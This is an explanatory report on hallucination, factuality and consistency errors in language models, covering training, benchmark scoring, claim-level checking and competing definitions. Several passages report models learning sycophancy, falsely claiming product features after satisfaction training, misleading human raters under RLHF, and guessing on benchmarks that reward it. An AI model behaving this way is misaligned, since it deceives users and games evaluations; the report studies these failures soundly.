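# Hallucination, factuality and consistency errors in language models, and how true statements combine to mislead

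## How language models write and how their claims are checked

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and report on research. Their text is fluent and often correct, but a model can state something false about the world, contradict the document a user gave it, or contradict itself. Many writers call some or all of these failures hallucination, a word with competing definitions. A model can also write what this report calls a misleading combination, a passage in which every statement is true but which leaves an ordinary reader believing something false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the failures of current systems.

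### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The bridge opened in", a month or a year gets a high probability and "soup" a very low one. The system picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

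The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x from the training collection. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Any model that predicts the next token can therefore generate text, although good prediction and good writing are different goals. The formula doesn't include whether x is true, so a false sentence in a familiar pattern can easily get a higher probability than a true one in an odd pattern.

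Splitting text into tokens causes some errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks, for instance D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, counts letters reliably.

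One might hope that cleaner training text would cure the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would not be enough. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, then set a test in which half the items come from error-free training text and half are random errors. The model "labels" an item valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then obeys

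error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text around that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier does well on it and the lower bound on errors in writing is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so on those absent from the training text the classifier's misclassification rate approaches one half and the bound approaches 100%. A related theorem covers facts that are rare in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries occur many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

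A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the theorem's bound does not apply to it because its probabilities are very different from those of ordinary text. The result therefore concerns models fresh from pretraining. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary from OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

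### Preference training

A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two stages that usually follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

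The usual formula for the reward model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. If A's reward is one point higher, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. In the idealised version of the next step, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities, and rescales them to sum to one. Truth affects the outcome only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it and prefer it. They often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model learns that preference.

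Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistake to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake earned the higher average reward. When they selected the highest-scoring of many answers, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore push a model towards or away from the truth, and on most of these prompts it pushed towards it.

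Training a model to please users can make it much less truthful. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set up a virtual shop where an assistant answered questions about products from a table of their features. They trained Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, for immediate user satisfaction. When the table didn't show whether a product had the desired feature, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the model still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. These rates come from an older model and a deliberately narrow reward, so they may not hold for current models. Liang and colleagues attribute the change more to what the model reported than to any loss of information about the products, so better knowledge alone would not have fixed it.

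Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that preference training raised human approval of a model's answers by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found two faults in the reading task. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question, and the reward model had not received the story at all. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, preference training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original settings and used no human evaluators. Still, the most likely lesson is that a reward model without access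 to the evidence can reward an answer only for how it sounds.

The tests that developers compete on also reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in each question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold t of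 75% and 9 points at 90%. Under both penalties, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models of late 2025, scored below zero and so did worse than a program that always abstained would have.

### Retrieval

Many systems look things up before they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the prompt. The source is the text the model is meant to work from, whether that is these documents or an article that a user wants summarised.

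Retrieval reduces errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't change the incentives. When a search finds nothing decisive, a model still scores better under the usual scoring by answering than by admitting ignorance. Search also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters already in the prompt. The source itself may be wrong, and a summary that agrees with it will repeat its mistakes. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

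### Claims, entailment and model judges

Checking is easiest to follow in a small example. An invented source contains three statements: a bridge opened in May 1931, a flood killed two quarry workers nearby in March 1931, and the bridge's engineer resigned in 1933 to teach.

Checkers usually begin by splitting an answer into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. Some papers call them atomic facts. A language model normally does the splitting, following written instructions. In the procedure from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model first selects the sentences that contain something checkable. It then decontextualises each sentence (rewrites it so that it keeps its meaning when read alone), works out how its parts relate, and splits it into claims. Selection matters because hypotheticals and illustrations assert nothing,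 and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting them can penalise a model unfairly.

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prints stricter instructions about wording. The splitter must preserve dates, quantities and negations, separate the halves of a conjunction if they could receive different verdicts, and add no fact that isn't in the answer. "The bridge opened in May 1931 and cost two lives" becomes two claims, and the invented source supports only the first.

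Claims are compared with the source by testing for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bridge opened in May 1931" entails "The bridge opened in 1931", but not the reverse, since the bridge could have opened in June. *EvoTrustRAG* labels a claim "supported" if the source entails it and "contradicted" if the source directly supports something incompatible, such as a different opening year. It would label a claim that the bridge has four arches "not enough information", because the source doesn't mention arches. An answer fails unless all its claims are supported. This test measures faithfulness to the source, which guarantees truth only if the source is correct.

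Checking thousands of claims against their sources takes people a long time, so a second language model often acts as judge, but it makes mistakes too. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini label assistants' answers for faults such as vague qualifiers and unverified claims, and compared its labels with those of human participants. It matched the human majority in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. But the people agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so the majority was often narrow. Judges probably do better at deciding whether a source contains a date than whether a phrase is evasive. Kalai and colleagues caution that even on questions with a single right answer, a model judge may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

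### Precision, recall and AUC-ROC

Two numbers, precision and recall, summarise a checked answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and FActScore, a well-known measure of factuality, is a precision score. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. A cautious one-sentence answer can have perfect precision but very low recall.

Precision and recall also describe programs that detect errors. A detector's precision is the share of the claims it flags that are wrong, and its recall is the share of the wrong claims that it flags. High precision is hard to achieve when errors are rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a detector flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 true claims, its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 16%.

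Many detectors give each claim a score and let the user choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct claims wrongly flagged at every threshold, and AUC-ROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so when errors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUC-ROC is high.

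How well a detection method works also depends heavily on the material. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had scored 99.3% at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did no better than chance on the wrong answers of their own preference-trained models. The faults in their training setup cast doubt on how typical those wrong answers were, but the method's success on planted errors did not carry over to this other kind.

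### The bridge summary

Suppose now that a model condenses the invented source to this: "The bridge opened in 1931. Two workers were killed. Its engineer resigned."

The source entails all three claims the splitter returns, so precision is 100%. But a reader will probably conclude that two men died building the bridge and that the engineer left in disgrace. According to the source, a flood killed quarry workers, and the engineer left two years later for a teaching job.

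Readers infer the missing links because people usually put facts side by side when they are related. None of the three sentences contains these links, so a splitter that must add nothing to the answer will never list them as claims. Checking the whole passage for entailment would not help either, because a source that entails each of the three statements also entails them together. Recall does fall when a summary omits details, but it can be the same for a misleading summary and a harmless one. If we count ten details in the source (the year and month of the opening; two deaths, the quarry, the flood, its nearness and its date; the resignation, its year and its reason), the summary keeps three. "The engineer resigned in 1933 to teach" also keeps three, but is not misleading.

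Decontextualisation offers the best chance of catching the problem. "Two workers were killed" is incomplete on its own because it doesn't identify the workers. A checker that fills the gap from the summary may write "Two workers were killed building the bridge", which the source does not support. A checker that fills it from the source will write "Two quarry workers were killed in a flood", which passes. The original sentence also passes if left unchanged. The verdict on the deaths therefore depends on how the checker words the claim before comparing it with the source. The claim "The bridge's engineer resigned" is harder to catch because it is true and clear without added context, yet it still hints at disgrace when it follows the sentence about the deaths.

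## What hallucination, factuality and consistency mean

Whether the bridge summary contains an error depends on what counts as an error, and researchers disagree about that. Much of the disagreement is over the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means perceiving something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues note that computer-vision researchers first borrowed it in a favourable sense, for programs that filled in missing detail in an image. Translation researchers later applied it to translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. It now covers almost any false or unsupported output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found that the definition had drifted and that researchers' definitions differed from what affected users experience.

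### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Most later work builds on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations that comes from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any part of its text was unsupported by the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it indicates that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, as when another model called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

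Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four systems contained a hallucination, most often an extrinsic one. Those systems predate today's chatbots, so the rates don't describe current models. The annotators also found hallucinations in 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, because these were the articles' opening sentences, which often give facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The definition therefore measures departures from the source, which a good writer with background knowledge often makes.

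Ji and colleagues popularised a slightly different wording, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one if the article doesn't mention those trials.

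This change moved some cases from one category to the other, because the newer wording depends on how the finished statement relates to the source rather than on where the material came from. The London article doesn't say whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would be extrinsic under the newer wording.

### Errors about the world and errors about the prompt

Chatbots often answer without any source, so an evaluator can only check the answer against facts about the world. Huang and colleagues therefore divided hallucination into factuality and faithfulness errors. A factuality error may contradict known facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. It may also be a fabrication, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Huang and colleagues also count overclaiming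 as fabrication, as in the statement that the tower is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement.

In this scheme, a faithfulness error is output that conflicts with the instruction, the context or its own logic. A model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish ignores the instruction if it replies that the capital is Paris. A summary conflicts with the context if it places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the original text places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. An answer that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3 conflicts with its own logic.

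The last answer is also false, so it belongs in both halves of the scheme. Categories in longer lists overlap even more. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has separate categories for factual errors and ethical violations, and ChatGPT's false statement that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery fits both. Two studies can therefore sort the same errors differently and report different rates for each type.

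### HalluLens: what the model had access to

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that Huang and colleagues combine two separate problems. They would judge factuality against the world, and hallucination against the model's training data and input. Under this definition, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input.

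In their examples, a user asks in December 2024, after the Paris Games, about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that Tokyo hosted them in 2021. This answer is false but agrees with the training data, so it is a factuality error but not a hallucination. Answering Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is factually correct, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input.

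Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factuality errors because the two need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less, but it will still lack the facts it was missing. Retrieval can supply those facts, such as the newer one about Paris.

Their definition does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it so, awkwardly, a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so *HalluLens* assumes that most leading models have trained on Wikipedia, and asks about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, that no training data should contain.

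Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says a correct answer can still be a hallucination if it is off topic or more detailed than the user requested. Some researchers use the word only for errors that a model makes with confidence.

### A definition with an explicit reference world

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to combine the competing definitions into one. In their example, a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

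Their solution is to make evaluators state three things before judging an answer:

- the reference world W, which contains the facts and rules that count as true for the task;
- the view V, which is the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy P, which settles what to believe when two sources disagree.

The evaluator then extracts the set of claims C(y) from the output y. A truth function T labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given the prompt x. The output hallucinates if and only if

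there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false.

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination only if the supplied sentence overrides general knowledge. One false claim is enough to make a response a hallucination, even if the rest is correct. For example, suppose a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion falls short of analysts' expectations. A summary that gives the right revenue but says it exceeded expectations is a hallucination.

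The label "unknown" complicates the claim to have unified the older definitions. Liu and colleagues describe a model that names a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country, and gives it two million inhabitants. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no capital, so the first claim is false. The document doesn't mention a population, so the second claim is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. Summarisation researchers would call it an extrinsic hallucination. The formula can count such additions as hallucinations only if the evaluator also stipulates that anything missing from the source is false.

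Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for mistaken pictures of the world. Suppose an agent, a model that can operate software, has to click "Submit" on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. It hallucinates if it announces that it is clicking "Submit", but makes a planning error if it sees both buttons correctly and chooses the wrong one. They also exclude confident guesses that a model makes because training rewarded them. However, their formula depends only on the output, so it counts a false guess as a hallucination whatever caused it.

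*HalluWorld*, a companion benchmark by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), applies the definition to chess positions, computer terminals and small maps. The researchers know the full state of each world, so a program can mark every answer exactly. On the maps, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 0.4% of questions about directly visible things and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what a fire or flood would do next. Claude Opus 4.6, run without extended reasoning, got 3.7% and 20.1% wrong. Both models date from the first half of 2026. The benchmark counts a wrong prediction about a flood as a hallucination, though many people would call it a reasoning mistake.

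The definition of hallucination can determine whether it is avoidable. Cossio describes a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate, where hallucinating means differing from the single correct output on at least one input. The proof lists every version of every model in order, and every possible question in order. It then sets the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second to differ from the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. This shows that such a set of correct answers exists, but it gives no error rate for ordinary questions. Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, whereas OpenAI treats abstaining as the way to avoid hallucinating.

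### True or false, supported or unsupported

Much of the confusion clears up if we judge each claim twice, against the world and against the source. To show all the possibilities with the bridge example, suppose also that the engineer really resigned in 1934, so the source has the wrong year, and that the bridge has four arches, which the source doesn't mention.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
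|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | "The bridge opened in May 1931." | "The engineer resigned in 1933." The source has the wrong year. |
| **Not supported by the source** | "The engineer resigned in 1934." This contradicts the source. "The bridge has four arches." The source doesn't mention arches. | "The bridge opened in 1935." This contradicts the source. "The bridge has six arches." The source doesn't mention arches. |

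Factuality errors are in the right-hand column and unfaithful claims are in the bottom row. Only unfaithful claims are classed as intrinsic or extrinsic, and the class doesn't determine whether a claim is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, gives the example of a passage saying that water has a smell. A summary of it that says water is odourless is true but unfaithful.

True details that are missing from the source can be common in summaries. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 2,838 names, dates and other specific items in 800 summaries by BART, a model of that period. The source supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. In one summary, the model helped the reader by expanding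 the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

By this count, about half of the additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of hallucinations were erroneous even in the best system they tested. The two studies used different models and also counted errors differently. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, while Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false even if the rest were true.

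A test meant to identify false answers can be unreliable if its labels depend on agreement with a reference text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines this problem. In one comparison, such labels wrongly flagged 52.9% of correct answers. Many of these answers were flagged because they added correct details, and the figure fell to 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra details.

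### Models that silently correct a source

A model can also replace a source's false statement with a true one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, imagine a teacher asking for a summary of an essay in which a student calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, its statements about Confucius are true, but it gives the teacher a false impression of the essay.

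To measure this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names, places and other entities with wrong ones. One method turned an entity into a list of numbers representing its meaning, added random noise and chose the vocabulary item closest to the result. The other asked a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the altered texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. A program recorded a silent correction when the original entity appeared in the output and the planted one did not.

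With the noise method, GPT-4o's summaries restored the original in 5.35% of cases, kept the planted error in 10.66%, included both versions in 0.65% and mentioned neither in 83.34%. The overall correction rate is low partly because summaries are short and usually leave out the altered detail. When a summary included either version, GPT-4o had silently corrected the text about a third of the time. For entities central to the text's theme, the correction rate across all cases rose to 20.51%. Larger models generally made more corrections than smaller ones from the same family.

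The rate of silent correction depended heavily on how the errors were planted. With plausible substitutes, GPT-4o's overall rate was only 2.11%, or about a tenth of the cases where either version survived. The noise method reduces a name of several words to a single vocabulary item, so some of its replacements may have looked like obvious mistakes. When Li and colleagues excluded entities that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's rate with plausible substitutes in the first quarter of each text fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. There is good evidence that silent correction happens, but weaker evidence of how often. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

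A short instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which suits the teacher. For a reader who wants to know about Confucius, a better summary would report what the essay says and point out the mistake, making it both faithful and factual.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers also use "consistency" in different senses. In work on summaries, it usually means agreement with the source, which is also called faithfulness. An answer that gives 1935 as the year the bridge opened is inconsistent with a source that gives 1931.

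Consistency can also mean agreement within one answer. If an answer says that the bridge opened in 1931 and later calls 1932 the year before the opening, at least one statement is false, and a reader can tell without looking anything up. Cossio classes a summary that gives two different birth years for the same person as an intrinsic hallucination, although it contradicts itself as well as the article it summarizes. The two kinds of consistency can conflict, because a faithful summary of a source that contradicts itself may have to repeat the contradiction.

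In the remaining sense, a model is consistent if its answers to equivalent prompts agree. A model that answers 1931 to "When did the bridge open?" and 1932 to "In what year did the bridge first carry traffic?" is inconsistent if the bridge carried no traffic before it opened. This can happen even when neither answer contradicts itself. Consistent answers can still be false, because a model can give the same wrong year to both questions.

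### The bridge summary under each definition

The misleading summary from the bridge example read, "The bridge opened in 1931. Two workers were killed. Its engineer resigned." The verdicts on it here are the author's inferences from the wording of the published definitions.

If we judge the summary only by what its sentences state, it contains no error under any definition. Its claims belong in the top left cell of the table, they don't contradict one another, and a model could produce the same summary from every version of the prompt.

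An ordinary reader will infer that two men died building the bridge and that the engineer left in disgrace, and the verdict changes if these inferences are included. The source does not support the first belief, so it would be an extrinsic hallucination in the terms of Ji and colleagues. The second would be intrinsic, because it conflicts with the reason the source gives for the resignation. Both beliefs also fit the scheme of Huang and colleagues, which has a category for false relations between real things, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb when he only improved it. The summary arguably fails the instruction too, since a person who asks for a summary wants the meaning of the account, but counting that as hallucination would make every poor summary one.

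The bridge summary's error is closest to the original idea of an intrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues meant output that misrepresents a document by rearranging its own material, as the bridge summary does. But their annotators had to mark the unsupported words, and the bridge summary has none. Readers infer its false connection themselves, whereas the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" states one explicitly.

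The definition in *HalluLens* is the hardest to extend to true statements that mislead in combination. Suppose the model wrote the summary from memory, and the source was part of its training data. Each sentence then meets the definition, which only requires support from some part of the training data. Extending it would require a different test, of whether the training data supports the overall impression.

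Liu and colleagues word their unified definition in two ways, which would give different answers. Their introduction says that a model hallucinates when its outputs "imply" false claims, which would include the engineer's disgrace, but their formal definition covers only the claims "expressed" in the output, which would leave it out. They let the designer of each evaluation decide how to extract claims, so an evaluator can add the implied ones to C(y) and apply the rest of the formula unchanged.

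### Whether to call it hallucination

There is a reasonable case for extending "hallucination" to cover misleading combinations. A reader who wrongly concludes that the engineer left in disgrace is as misinformed as if the summary had said so. Most customers will probably take a low advertised hallucination rate to mean that they can trust the summaries. Leaving misleading combinations out of the count would give developers less reason to fix them. Liu and colleagues also describe hallucination as a mismatch between the real world and the world an output implies, and the bridge summary fits that description well.

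The case against is stronger. People can usually agree on whether a sentence states a date, but they differ in what they infer from a passage, and some would see no link between the deaths and the bridge. An evaluator would therefore need evidence about readers before labelling a passage. The remedies differ too, which is the reason Bang and colleagues give for separating hallucination from factuality. Retrieving more facts or training the model to say "I don't know" won't repair a summary whose facts are already correct. The writer has to restore a missing detail, such as the flood or the teaching job.

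The word "hallucination" also fits badly because it suggests perceiving something that isn't there, and the bridge summary contains nothing invented. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, philosophers object to applying the word even to false statements, because a model produces text without regard to truth and doesn't misperceive anything. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, not hallucinating. Naming and counting such errors separately would let a developer report that a system's claims are accurate but its summaries still mislead.

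## Measuring factuality one claim at a time

Researchers usually measure the factuality of long answers with a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. A checker splits each answer into claims, looks up evidence for them, judges each claim separately and reports the share that the evidence supports.

### FActScore step by step

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and asked three AI systems for a biography of each. They excluded replies in which the system declined to answer. A language model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then compared every claim with the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost about $4 each to check.

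For a single answer y, the score is

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Suppose a model writes 30 claims about a well-known engineer and 10 about an obscure one, and Wikipedia supports 24 of the first set and 5 of the second. The model declines to write about a third engineer, so that prompt is left out of the average. The two answers score 80% and 50%, so the FActScore is 65%. Pooling all 40 claims would give 72.5%, but the formula gives every answer the same weight, however long it is.

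In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography. On the same kind of biography prompt, five OpenAI models from 2025 had error rates of 1.0% to 5.7% with web browsing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, seven models had error rates of 3.7% to 37.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, so some of these models depended heavily on search.

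An unsupported claim may still be true. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, a third contradicted particular words in a Wikipedia sentence. For example, Perplexity had named a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Annotators had rejected almost a quarter of the 30 because the relevant pages didn't mention them, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Irrelevant claims also lower the score because they stay in the total. By the published figures, leaving them out would raise Perplexity's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

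Asking about a life that the checker knows completely avoids the problem of gaps in Wikipedia. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography. He also had language models look for the false statements, and the best reached an F1 of 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. But a single biography is a very small sample, and few people can offer theirs as a test.

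Because human checking is slow and expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the claim is true or false. With the best checker for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. The score can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller checker, but its scores were further from the human ones on two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

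FActScore also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England correctly states that she lost her place in the line of succession but doesn't explain how she regained it and became queen. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

### SAFE and checking by web search

Wikipedia doesn't cover everything people ask about, so later checkers search the web. The best known is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, whose steps Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe in *HALLUHARD*. A model first rewrites the answer as claims that each make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

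SAFE receives only the short extracts in search results, so it can miss evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document. It may then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it. It works best on facts that an encyclopedia would state in a sentence.

SAFE also measures recall, to keep short answers from scoring well just because they make few claims that could be wrong. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by a target number, K, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, so its precision is 80%. If K is 40, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 62%. If K is 20, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 89%. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) object in *TriQua* that the choice of K is subjective. In this example, lowering K from 40 to 20 raises the same answer's F1 by 27 points.

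### Short-answer tests and the reward for guessing

Short-answer tests don't require splitting a response into claims. SimpleQA contains 4,326 factual questions, each with one undisputed answer, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. A grader only has to compare the model's reply with the reference answer.

Search makes such questions much easier. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of them correctly. About 3% of the questions are faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, frontier models of late 2025 at default settings scored from 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 71% (Gemini 3 Pro).

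Scoring such a test by accuracy rewards guessing, since a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains errors.

Under their proposed penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing scores better than abstaining only if p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to p > t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint gives 2, but the formula and the 2026 version both give 3). A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

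An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how scoring affects which models look best. They had each of four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When each error lost a point, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. The other three models followed the same pattern.

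Kalai and colleagues concede that stating the penalty in each question is unlike ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to abstain only when the prompt mentions a penalty. Unlike accuracy, which rewards guessing, FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can raise its score by answering only about people it knows well.

### HalluHard and the newest results

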